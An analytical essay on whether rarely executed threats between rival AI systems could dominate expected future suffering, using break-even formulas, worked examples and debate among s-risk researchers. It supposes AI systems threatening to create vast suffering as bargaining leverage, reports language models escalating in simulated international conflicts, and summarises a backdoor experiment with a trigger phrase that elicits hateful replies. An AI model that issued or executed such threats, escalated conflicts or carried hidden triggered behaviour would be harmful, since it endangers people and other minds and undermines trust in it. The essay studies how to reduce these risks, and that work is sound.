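# Rarely Executed Threats and the Expected Suffering from AI Conflict

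## What an executed threat is and why its expected cost is disputed

Powerful AI systems with different goals may one day bargain with each other, and bargaining creates opportunities for threats. Some AI safety researchers worry that AI systems will threaten to cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history, and will sometimes carry out these threats. Sceptics reply that rivals more intelligent than any human would almost always settle, because carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off. The worried researchers respond that if the suffering in the remaining cases were vast, those few cases could still account for most of the expected future suffering. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how groups with different values might share the future, makes this argument briefly, stating that even small risks of executed threats "can easily eat into the expected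 value" of a world in which such groups bargain.

### How a threat works

A threat is one party's announcement that it will harm another unless it gets something it wants. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a post on a website about risks of future suffering, gives an example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She says she will press it unless Bob pays her $1,000. If he refuses, she either presses the button or does nothing.

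| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |

An executed threat is one whose harm the threatener actually inflicts, usually because the target refused or the two sides misjudged each other. In this example, Alice executes her threat by pressing the button. A payment from Bob would only transfer money, while pressing the button destroys $10,500 and leaves both of them worse off than any other outcome would. Once Bob has refused, Alice can no longer get the $1,000, so pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing.

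Alice may still have reasons to press the button. A threat that Bob knows to be empty gets her nothing, so she has a reason to commit in advance to pressing it, and she may then have to do it. If she expects to threaten other people later, pressing the button also makes her next threat more believable. But it marks her as someone to avoid or punish, and the post's tentative judgement is that reputation counts against the threatener in most cases.

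Bob's payment is a little like an ordinary purchase, since he hands over money and gets something he prefers. Extortion differs from trade in how it compares with a default, which is roughly what each party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own ends. Trade leaves both parties better off than they would be under the default, while extortion threatens to leave the target worse off than that. The distinction can be unclear because people disagree about what the default is.

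The execution rate is the share of threats made that the threateners carry out. If 100 threateners each make a threat, 97 targets give in, two threateners back down and one carries out the threat, the rate is 1 percent. The rate doesn't count threats that are never made, so a world could have a high execution rate and very few executed threats.

### Why sceptics expect execution to be rare

The sceptics start from the fact that conflict is wasteful. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly when everyone involved would have preferred another available outcome, and asks why rational agents would ever end up in one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Clifton thinks conflict remains possible, but grants that AGIs might have ways to avoid it that human rivals lack. An AGI could let its rival inspect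 a copy of it until the rival understands what the AGI has committed to. Two AGIs could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

The optimistic view is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* credits Allan Dafoe with naming this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), robust AI systems might also avoid some of the errors that escalate human conflicts, because they can take in more information and consider more possible outcomes. The same work describes an experiment in which all five language models tested showed some escalation while playing the leaders of rival nations. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about far more capable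 systems.

Suppose Alice and Bob could read each other's minds perfectly, as two programs might if each could inspect the other's code. Alice might make no threat because she sees that Bob will refuse, or Bob might give in because he sees that Alice has irrevocably committed herself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious answer as to which would happen, but Alice carries out no threat in either case. On this optimistic argument, a threat is executed only if someone makes a mistake or cannot see something in time. Clifton replies that even very capable agents may have to commit themselves before they know what their rivals have committed to.

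*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly from the natural world that powerful agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. The essay is about humans and AI, so it applies to rival AI systems only by analogy.

Proponents accept much of this. DiGiovanni writes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that an AI which might cause suffering through conflict would have an incentive to avoid that outcome, since it is worse for all parties after the fact. But that incentive does not establish whether AIs would execute one threat in a hundred or one in a trillion.

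### Suffering risks

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale that is significant relative to all expected future suffering. DiGiovanni uses a phrase from Althaus and Gloor (2016), "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Some writers compare with present suffering instead. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than exists today. He therefore excludes factory farming, although by DiGiovanni's figures the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020.

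Because s-risks are defined relative to expected future suffering, the threshold for calling a catastrophe an s-risk depends on the forecast. The catastrophe must be larger for someone who expects enormous suffering from other causes than for someone who expects little.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about:

- **Agential s-risks** come from suffering that someone inflicts on purpose. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology would be an example.
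- **Incidental s-risks** come from suffering that is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) imagines trillions of artificial minds doing computational labour under terrible conditions, because that happens to be an efficient way to get the work done.
- **Natural s-risks** involve no powerful agent at all. Wild animals might be suffering from hunger, disease and predation on a great many planets.

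Executed threats are agential s-risks, but unlike a cruel dictator, the threatener need not want anyone to suffer. The threatener uses suffering as a means to an end, and might be just as content to threaten something else if it worked as well.

Whether executed threats outweigh every other source of expected suffering depends on how large the other sources are. Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds, partly because astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere, which leaves incidental suffering as the main known alternative. Baumann also warns that the s-risks people can now describe may make up only a small fraction of the total, with the rest coming from s-risks nobody has thought of, so the comparison has to include those too.

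### How a threat between AI systems could involve suffering

Two AI systems that are both indifferent to suffering have no reason to threaten each other with it. A system built only to maximise steel production, for example, would respond to threats against its furnaces but not to threats of suffering. Such threats give leverage when the target would give something up to prevent the suffering. A system can care about suffering in this sense without having feelings.

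Forethought describes the simplest case, in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. So Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will then spend on things he does not value at all. Whatever Bob chooses, he will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never been involved.

The same structure can arise between machines. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, considers an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned what humans want, for instance by observing their behaviour. A second system that wants those resources could look for the most effective way to violate those human preferences. Baumann's example is killing people. If the preferences include a strong aversion to suffering, the threatener could also create suffering, and with enough computing power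 it might do so by running huge numbers of digital minds. Whether digital minds can suffer is philosophically controversial, as DiGiovanni notes. If they cannot, a threatener would need living creatures and could not use digital minds to create suffering on an astronomical scale.

The leverage exists because somebody at least partly succeeded in building a system that protects what humans value. Making the system indifferent to what humans value would remove both the leverage and the protection.

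Threats can do damage without anyone executing them, because a target that gives in loses resources. This loss is separate from the suffering that execution would cause, and some proposed remedies address only execution. One is the surrogate goal, an extra goal that a designer gives an AI agent so that threats will target something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a business dispute. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has instructed the agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob is unharmed.

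To test whether language models could follow such a policy, Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate one. Instructing the model to respond to both threats in the same way worked poorly. Further training worked much better, as did a procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary kind, and responds to the translation. The experiment measured how models respond to small commercial threats, not how often superintelligent systems would execute large ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a group that works on reducing s-risks, has begun drafting policies for AI companies based on the wider family of bargaining methods that includes surrogate goals.

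### Expected disvalue

The expected value of a gamble is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. Expected disvalue is the same sum for badness. If the possible outcomes have badness d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, then

expected disvalue = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

Suppose a homeowner faces two hazards in a given year. A burst pipe has a 1 in 20 chance and would cost $2,000, which adds $100 to the expected loss. A fire that destroys the house has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cost $300,000, which adds $300. The total expected loss is $400, and three quarters of it comes from the fire, even though it is fifty times less likely.

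Bob can do the same calculation about Alice's button. Paying costs him $1,000. If he thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she would really press it, refusing has an expected cost of $500. If he cares only about the average, he should refuse at 5 percent and pay at anything above 10 percent. If he estimates 5 percent and refuses, Alice may still carry out the threat and he would lose everything, even though he may have made no error in reasoning.

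One of the two disputes about executed threats is whether they contribute more expected suffering than everything else combined. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, and gives general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have an incentive to shape the future around goals other than suffering. The case for working on s-risks needs their probability to be low but not negligible. Forethought argues that even a small fraction of resources spent on executing threats could wipe out most of the future's value if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones or take far fewer resources to produce, but it admits that it hasn't looked into threats in any depth. The Center on Long-Term Risk assumes, without arguing for it, that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict are high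 enough to deserve attention. It expects people to disagree mainly about how likely and how large the different conflicts would be. Neither organization's work settles how much expected suffering executed threats contribute.

The other part is about what to do with the sum once it has been calculated. People do not always follow the average. The homeowner might well pay $500 to insure against an expected loss of $400, because losing the house would be ruinous, and few people would call that foolish. When probabilities are extremely small, people are often inclined to give the risk less weight than the sum implies, since a rule that always follows the sum can let a tiny chance of something vast override everything else, which philosophers call fanaticism. The probabilities may also be unreliable, because no one has records of threats between superintelligent systems like the long records insurers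 have of house fires. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that treating probabilities as known is a simplification in almost any real decision.

Someone can accept one half of the proponents' case without accepting the other. They could agree that executed threats dominate expected suffering but decline to let such a remote possibility guide their choices. Someone else might base their choices on expected suffering but think its largest source is the suffering of digital workers whom nobody threatened.

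## How a rare event can dominate expected suffering

The homeowner's fire was fifty times less likely than the burst pipe but still made up most of the expected loss. Proponents make the same argument about executed threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that several agential s-risks are among the largest s-risks in expectation. It has also suggested that the largest sources of expected suffering may include strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people with AI assistance. It made this suggestion alongside its 2020 research agenda, which still influences its priorities, according to its *Research* page. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* likewise describes the group as primarily concerned with AI systems that deliberately create suffering during conflict.

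In *S-risks*, a talk to effective altruists, Daniel (2017) warned against arguing that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do simply because they are the worst risks. Besides a risk's severity, someone choosing what to work on needs to know how likely it is, how easily people can reduce it, and how many people are already trying.

Readers of the forum LessWrong then discussed the talk in a thread also titled *S-risks*. One poster, cousin_it, argued that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an existential catastrophe such as human extinction without being a million times less likely, in which case people should focus on s-risks. The poster still thought s-risks were much less likely than extinction, but no longer thought this made it fine not to worry about them.

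### The break-even execution rate

Suppose the future contains at most one serious threat to cause suffering. Then

expected suffering from executed threats = P × r × S

where P is the probability that someone makes the threat, r is the execution rate, and S is the severity, meaning how much suffering the threat contains if the threatener carries it out. If there could be many threats, P becomes the expected number of them. S is a single average here, although severity could vary enormously from one threat to another.

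A rival source of suffering with probability Q and severity T contributes Q × T. Executed threats contribute more whenever P × r × S is larger than Q × T. Dividing both sides by P × S gives the break-even execution rate:

r* = (Q × T) ÷ (P × S)

Suppose the rival has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, a serious threat has a 1 in 100 chance, and an executed threat would be a million times as severe as the rival. The break-even rate is then 1 in 100,000, so the two sources would contribute equally even if threateners backed down 99,999 times out of 100,000. But if an executed threat would be only five times as severe, the break-even rate is 200 percent. This is impossible, so the rival would contribute more even if threateners carried out every threat.

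Sceptics who expect execution to be rare therefore need to estimate how rare, while proponents need to specify how bad executed threats would be and what they are comparing them with. If the claim is that threats outweigh all other sources of suffering combined, Q × T has to be the sum over those sources. Some of those sources are also deliberate. The Center on Long-Term Risk now has a separate agenda on malevolent AI, meaning AI that would want to create suffering if it got the chance. Such an AI could cause suffering without threatening anyone, so that suffering counts among the other sources and raises the break-even rate.

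### Why cosmic scale cancels

A factor of a million seems plausible mainly because the future could be very large. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) points out that the Sun emits many orders of magnitude more energy than all life on Earth uses, and that efficient computers could run minds on far less energy than animals need. A civilization that spread across the galaxy could create so much suffering that all the suffering in Earth's history would be negligible by comparison.

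But the other sources of suffering could grow as well. Shulman estimates the pain in a large future by multiplying the energy that goes into producing it by the pain per unit of energy. The same idea splits severity into three parts:

severity = R × f × i

Here R is the total resources that the civilization commands, f is the share of them that goes into the activity causing the suffering, and i is the intensity, or suffering per unit of resources. Using subscripts for threats and for incidental suffering, the comparison becomes

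threats ÷ incidental suffering = (P × r × R × f_threat × i_threat) ÷ (Q × R × f_incidental × i_incidental)

R appears on both sides and cancels. A civilization with a thousand times the resources could carry out a threat against a thousand times as many minds, but it could also run a thousand times as many digital workers. The probability that anyone settles space also cancels, as long as both kinds of suffering depend on settlement. The comparison then depends only on each source's probability, share of resources, and intensity.

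Most of the incidental suffering DiGiovanni lists would grow in this way. Besides forced digital labour, he describes civilizations running detailed simulations of evolution, perhaps to predict what other intelligent species are like. The simulated animals might suffer from hunger and predation as real ones do. Settlers might also carry wildlife to other planets without protecting it.

Scale does matter when the two sides draw on different resources. If the comparison is with factory farming that never leaves Earth, and the threatener controls a galaxy, R no longer cancels and the threatener's side is vastly larger. So the size of the future is a strong reason to think that s-risks could outweigh today's suffering, but a much weaker reason to think that executed threats outweigh the other suffering of a large future.

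### What happens when the inputs change

The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a serious threat, and 1 in 1,000 such threats is executed. The probability of an executed threat is then 1 in 100,000.

| | Probability | Share of resources | Intensity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed threat | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.0001 |
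| Incidental suffering | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The two products are equal because the executed threat, although 10,000 times less likely, uses a hundred times the resources and causes a hundred times as much suffering per unit of resources.

The balance is easy to upset. Changing any single input by a factor of ten makes one source ten times as large as the other:

| Input | Starting value | Threats contribute ten times as much if it is | Threats contribute a tenth as much if it is |
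|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a serious threat | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Execution rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of resources, threat | 1 in 10 | all of them | 1 in 100 |
| Intensity, threat | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Probability of incidental suffering | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | certain |
| Share of resources, incidental | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Intensity, incidental | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

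Threats account for about 91 percent of the two sources combined when they contribute ten times as much as the other source, and about 9 percent when they contribute a tenth as much. If all seven inputs were off by a factor of ten in the same direction, one source would be ten million times the other. Because the formula only multiplies its inputs, a proportional change in the execution rate matters no more than the same change in any other input. A sceptic could accept a high execution rate and still be right that threats contribute less, because of differences in resources or intensity.

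The starting values for resources probably favor the proponents. A threatener gains nothing directly from carrying out a threat, so it has a reason to use as few resources as it can. Incidental suffering comes from activities that somebody finds useful, and those could take up much of an economy. If those activities also used a tenth of all resources, incidental suffering would contribute a hundred times as much to expected suffering as executed threats.

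The proponents' case is stronger on intensity. Shulman uses the word "dolorium" for computing hardware arranged to produce as much pain as possible per unit of energy, and he expects computers doing other tasks to matter orders of magnitude less, for good or ill. A threatener that wants the most leverage from the fewest resources has a reason to build something like dolorium, whereas someone running digital workers does not, and might even be able to design workers that hardly suffer. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear how feasible that would be, but if it is very easy, he doesn't expect an s-risk from digital labour by default.

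In the LessWrong thread, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that even people who care only about reducing suffering should worry only about optimized suffering, the kind somebody has designed to be as bad as possible. He thought most of the scenarios under discussion were unlikely to produce it, with conflict the main exception. This supports the proponents' view of which s-risks matter most, though Christiano did not think s-risks should be most people's main concern.

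### Is an s-risk a million times worse than extinction?

Christiano agreed with cousin_it that anyone who really believes in a ratio of a million to one should be concerned mostly with s-risks, but he objected to how people arrive at such a ratio. He wrote that they should divide the expected badness of an s-risk by the expected badness of extinction, rather than work out the ratio separately for each possibility and then average the ratios.

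The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose an s-risk has a badness of 100, and there are two equally likely views of how much happiness extinction would prevent:

| | Badness of the s-risk | Badness of extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future would have had little happiness | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| The future would have had a lot of happiness | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The two ratios average 50.5. But the expected badness is 100 for the s-risk and 50.5 for extinction, so the ratio of the expectations is only about 2.

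An example shows why the smaller figure is the right one. Suppose a donor can lower the chance of the s-risk by one percentage point or the chance of extinction by ten. The first option prevents an expected badness of 1 and the second prevents 5.05, so the donor should choose the second. Someone who used the average ratio would think the s-risk was 50.5 times as bad as extinction and would wrongly choose the first.

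The same correction can greatly reduce a ratio of a million. Christiano guessed that there was a more than 25 percent chance that a future civilization could produce good things as efficiently as bad ones. Suppose the chance is exactly 25 percent, and the s-risk is equally bad whether or not this is true. If it is true, extinction is as bad as the s-risk; otherwise, the s-risk is a million times worse than extinction. The average ratio is then about 750,000, but the ratio of the expectations is about 4.

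Christiano also guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction, and that the direct ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. Together these guesses imply that an s-risk would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as extinction for work on the two to be equally valuable. If an s-risk were a million times as bad, work on s-risks would be 1,000 times as valuable as work on extinction, but if it were only four times as bad, that work would be 1/250 as valuable.

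Both guesses are rough, and they cover all s-risks, not just executed threats. Daniel was less pessimistic about the probability. He argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, since both depend on much the same technology. But some of his main examples were accidents. For instance, the first sentient AI systems might be unable to communicate in language, and people might make them suffer without noticing. His argument therefore doesn't show that executed threats are nearly as likely as extinction.

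*S-risks*, a profile from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, offers a guess closer to Christiano's. It considers outcomes worse than extinction much less likely than extinction itself, and gives this as one reason the organization focuses more on extinction. The profile notes that the answer depends heavily on the definition, because a future could contain far more suffering than Earth's whole history and still contain so much happiness that many people would prefer it to extinction.

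### When moral views share no unit

Dividing one expected badness by another works only if both are in the same unit. In the example above, the uncertainty was about a fact, how much happiness the future would hold. People are often uncertain about values too. They may not know how much happiness would make up for an hour of agony, and they couldn't find out by learning more about energy or computers.

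Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, compares this problem to a puzzle in which one of two sealed envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one and reason that the other is equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much. On average it seems to hold 1.25 times as much as yours, so you should switch. But you could have reasoned the same way if you had picked the other envelope. The mistake is to measure the possible gain and the possible loss against different sums. If the envelopes hold $100 and $200, switching is equally likely to gain you $100 or lose you $100, so the average gain is zero.

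Tomasik, in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, argues that a fixed unit solves the puzzle for money and for other questions of fact, but not for moral uncertainty. He gives the example of Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies of cancer at 23 after several months of suffering. A traditional utilitarian thinks that Jim's life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering. A utilitarian who gives suffering more weight thinks it contained ten times as much suffering as happiness. Someone who finds the two views equally plausible might try to average them:

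| How the two views are put on one scale | Traditional view | Suffering-focused view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree about the happiness | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 100 = −90 | −40.5 |
| They agree about the suffering | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 | 4.05 |

Jim's life is bad on average in the first row and good in the second only because the rows use different scales. Both utilitarians hold the same views in each row. Tomasik thinks no scale is the right one, because multiplying all of a moral view's values by the same number doesn't change what the view recommends.

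For cousin_it's argument, this means that nobody can reach a ratio of a million to one by giving a suffering-focused view a small probability and multiplying by the huge numbers that view assigns to suffering. It also weakens Christiano's correction, because the ratio of about 4 depends on treating the uncertainty as factual and keeping the badness of the s-risk fixed. If the disagreement is purely moral, someone could keep the badness of extinction fixed instead and get an enormous ratio again.

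Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament where factions with different moral views bargain and split resources between their favourite projects. A faction doesn't gain influence by using bigger numbers. *The moral two envelopes problem* defends a project that estimates how much the welfare of different animals counts. It argues that Tomasik is right about some kinds of averaging, but that his worry doesn't apply to the project's method.

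### Other suffering, extinction and lost happiness

Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, bases the case for this focus on three ideas: people should focus on the long-term future, prioritize preventing severe suffering, and concentrate on the worst outcomes. The product formula supports only the last idea. The weight someone gives to suffering may also matter, depending on what they compare executed threats with.

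If we compare suffering from threats with other suffering, the weight of suffering relative to happiness cancels, much as cosmic scale did. A person who thinks suffering matters a hundred times more than happiness multiplies both sides by a hundred. So people with very different moral views can agree on whether threats are the largest source of suffering.

They may still disagree about intensity, which is partly a moral question. One person might say that an hour of the worst agony is as bad as 10 hours of a digital worker's distress, and another might say 1,000. That would change the result by a factor of a hundred. Some philosophers hold that no amount of mild suffering can be as bad as extreme suffering. On that view, even a tiny chance of an executed threat would outweigh any amount of mild incidental suffering. But it might not outweigh all incidental suffering, because some of the digital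 workers might be in agony too.

The comparison with extinction depends more on moral views. Most people think extinction is bad largely because it would prevent all future happiness. A view that counts only suffering gives this loss no weight, so it almost automatically implies a high ratio between s-risks and extinction, whatever the execution rate.

People who hold such a view also have to ask whether civilization's survival would increase or reduce suffering. Christiano thought that almost all s-risks arise because some civilizations hate suffering, which gives others a reason to threaten them with it. Wei Dai, another participant in the thread, found it just as plausible that such civilizations reduce suffering overall, and wanted to keep civilization going until people understood the question better. Christiano proposed a compromise in which everyone spends some time on s-risks and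 people with suffering-focused views do fewer things that make the world's destruction more likely.

How the suffering from executed threats compares with lost happiness depends on how efficiently a civilization could produce happiness. By default, Shulman expects the most intense possible pleasure and the most intense possible pain to take the same amount of energy. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that a future civilization spends a hundredth of its resources on happiness with an intensity of 100. The product is 0.1, a thousand times the 0.0001 from executed threats. The happiness would then matter far more to someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and the suffering would matter more only to someone who gives it over a thousand times the weight of happiness. Shulman thinks that even quite weak benevolence could be enough for happiness to outweigh suffering.

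Commenters on Shulman's post objected that severe pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves, while pleasure is hard to produce. Shulman answered that animals have this asymmetry because they evolved to avoid injury, and that designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy it. In the LessWrong thread he granted that causing pain is easier with current technology, but he didn't expect that to hold for anyone with fine control over a nervous system or a digital version of one. Knutsson (2017) disputes the claim that pleasure and pain are equally efficient, although he accepts that future beings could feel more of both than humans can. Neither side can test the claim yet, and it greatly affects the comparison with happiness but not the comparison with other suffering.

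The two amounts may also depend on each other. One commenter on Shulman's post argued that rivals would threaten extreme suffering in just those futures where powerful groups care about happiness and suffering. In other futures there would be few such threats, but nobody would create vast amounts of happiness either. Another commenter asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be as common as threats of extreme suffering.

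Not everyone agrees with weighing the totals. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing people to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent just so that others can enjoy a benefit that relieves nothing bad. He argues that a driver may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make someone else's pleasure more intense. He therefore concludes that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. His argument doesn't require executed threats to be the largest source of suffering.

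### Whether anyone can reduce the risk

The largest source of expected suffering isn't always the best one to work on. Suppose that executed threats made up 90 percent of expected suffering, and that a year of research could reduce that suffering by a thousandth. That would remove 0.09 percent of the total. If the same amount of research could reduce the other 10 percent by a fiftieth, it would remove 0.2 percent, more than twice as much.

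Christiano thought the best direct step against s-risks was to make civilization less vulnerable to extortion. But he considered this much less urgent than alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, because people with aligned AI could still deal with extortion later. He was more enthusiastic about research to understand s-risks better and look for new ways to reduce them. He thought this research might deserve some resources even from people who don't give suffering special weight.

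The Center on Long-Term Risk gives several reasons for working on the problem now. Alignment might fail early, leaving no trustworthy AI to hand the problem to. Even aligned systems would face bargaining problems when designing their successors, and might have little time to solve them. The group also sees a simple argument that its work is easier than alignment as a whole, since preventing catastrophic conflict is only one of many things people want from AI. But it admits that this may be wrong, because if alignment has already failed, changing how a misaligned system behaves in a conflict could be harder than preventing the misalignment would have been.

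Taylor describes a project by Julian Stastny that tackles this difficulty on a small scale. Stastny starts with a language model that replies with an expression of hatred, sometimes in capitals and sometimes in lower case, when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. He then trains the model to write in lower case on prompts without the trigger and checks whether the hateful reply changes to lower case too. If it does, developers might be able to remove the most harmful tendencies of a misaligned system without correcting all of its goals. Taylor is fairly uncertain whether results from current models will carry over to far more powerful ones, and expects much of the value of such research to come from the skills researchers gain.

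AI systems may also largely solve this problem without human intervention. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni studies changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two systems could agree to simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use such methods by default. He still wants to make this more likely, because an early mistake by AI systems or people could rule the methods out, and the conflicts they would prevent could be very large.

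A small improvement can matter even if AI systems are already likely to use these methods. Raising the chance that they do from 90 to 91 percent would remove a tenth of the remaining danger. If the chance were already 99.99 percent, research could remove very little danger. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing s-risks, so there has been little opportunity to find out which efforts make a difference.

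## What fat-tailed severity adds

The formula P × r × S uses a single average for severity, which can mislead when severity varies over many orders of magnitude. Suppose 90 out of every 100 executed threats have a severity of 1, nine have a severity of 100, and one has a severity of 10,000. The average is about 110, and the single worst threat contributes 91 percent of the total. Using the typical severity of 1 instead of the average would underestimate the expected suffering by a factor of about 110.

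Severity has a fat tail if extreme values are common enough to make up much of the average. Proponents can then concede that most executed threats would be fairly minor and still expect enormous suffering from the rest. A fat tail means S could be far larger than the severity of a typical threat, and it makes S much harder to estimate. The formula needs no new term, because S is the true average and already includes the worst cases.

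### Baumann's hypothesis

Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* considers all future suffering, whatever its cause. His "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis" is that the worst possible futures contain most of the expected suffering. To test it, we would rank the possible futures from worst to best, take the worst ones until their probabilities add up to 1 percent, and calculate their share of the expected suffering. He suggests counting the hypothesis as true if this share is more than 50 percent, or if the worst 5 percent of futures account for more than 80 percent. He admits that any threshold is arbitrary.

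He also proposes using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If L(α) is the share of expected suffering in the worst fraction α of futures, then

G = 2 × (the area under L(α) between α = 0 and α = 1) − 1

G is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and close to 1 if a few futures contain nearly all of it. Baumann suggests a threshold of about 0.75. For comparison, he gives the coefficient for global income as 0.61 to 0.68.

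The answer depends on what counts as an outcome. Total suffering might vary enormously between possibilities just because we don't know how big the universe is, and Baumann doubts that this variation should guide our choices. He prefers to compare the states that civilization might settle into, which differ in things like how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. He assigns each state the suffering we would expect from it given what we know today, which averages out the uncertainty about the universe.

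On this approach, Baumann finds only moderate support for the hypothesis. People pay extra attention to the worst wars, disasters and crimes, but they don't ignore the rest, and he sees no strong reason to treat future suffering very differently. One possible reason to do so is that most futures contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, which leaves room for some to be vastly worse. But he isn't sure that expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude between world states. Another possible reason is that researchers have described specific ways extreme suffering could come about, including threats. Baumann replies that "it seems very unlikely that large-scale threats will materialise in the future", and that people can tell equally plausible stories about a third world war.

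Baumann gives no estimate of how unlikely large-scale threats are, so the remark doesn't settle whether they contribute less than more likely sources of suffering. He advises spending a significant share of resources on the worst cases and the rest on other outcomes. He thinks extreme outcomes are more likely to dominate if we count total suffering and include all our uncertainty about the universe.

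### How much the worst 1 percent holds

Whether extreme outcomes dominate depends on the shape of the distribution. In a power law, also called a Pareto distribution, the chance that severity exceeds some value x is

P(severity > x) = (m ÷ x)^a

where m is the smallest possible severity and a is the tail index. A lower tail index means a fatter tail. If a is 2, outcomes ten times as severe are 100 times as rare; if a is 1, they are only ten times as rare.

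The share held by the worst fraction q of outcomes follows in three steps. The severity that outcomes exceed with probability q is m × q^(−1/a). The average severity above any threshold is a ÷ (a − 1) times the threshold, so the worst outcomes are on average q^(−1/a) times as severe as outcomes in general. Multiplying this ratio by their probability, q, gives

share of the worst q = q^(1 − 1/a)

This works only if a is greater than 1.

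Baumann thinks a lognormal distribution might suit future suffering better. This distribution arises when many independent factors multiply together, and the degree of conflict, the distribution of values and other influences on future suffering might combine this way. The parameter σ sets its spread. About two thirds of outcomes lie within a factor of e^σ of the median, which is 2.7 if σ is 1, 7.4 if it is 2, and 20 if it is 3. The worst 1 percent of outcomes account for a share of expected suffering equal to the probability that a standard normal variable is less than σ − 2.33.

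| Distribution | Share held by the worst 1 percent | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 2 | 10 percent | 0.33 |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 22 percent | 0.50 |
| Power law, a = 1.16 | 53 percent | 0.76 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9 percent | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37 percent | 0.84 |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 75 percent | 0.97 |

A power law with a tail index of 2 has a fat tail, but the worst 1 percent account for only a tenth of the total. Baumann's two measures can also give different results. For example, a lognormal distribution with σ = 2 passes his test for the Gini coefficient but fails his test for the worst 1 percent.

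Small changes in the inputs can determine whether the worst futures account for most of the expected suffering. Suppose that future suffering is the product of seven independent factors, and that each has a two in three chance of lying within a factor of three of its median. Then σ is about 2.9, and the worst 1 percent of futures account for 72 percent of the expected suffering. If that range is a factor of two instead, σ is about 1.8 and the share falls to 31 percent.

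### The evidence from war

Nobody has data on the severity of threats between AI systems. The nearest thing researchers have measured is deaths in wars, which also result from conflicts that rivals failed to settle peacefully. The Second World War killed about 16.6 million people in battle, while the median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*).

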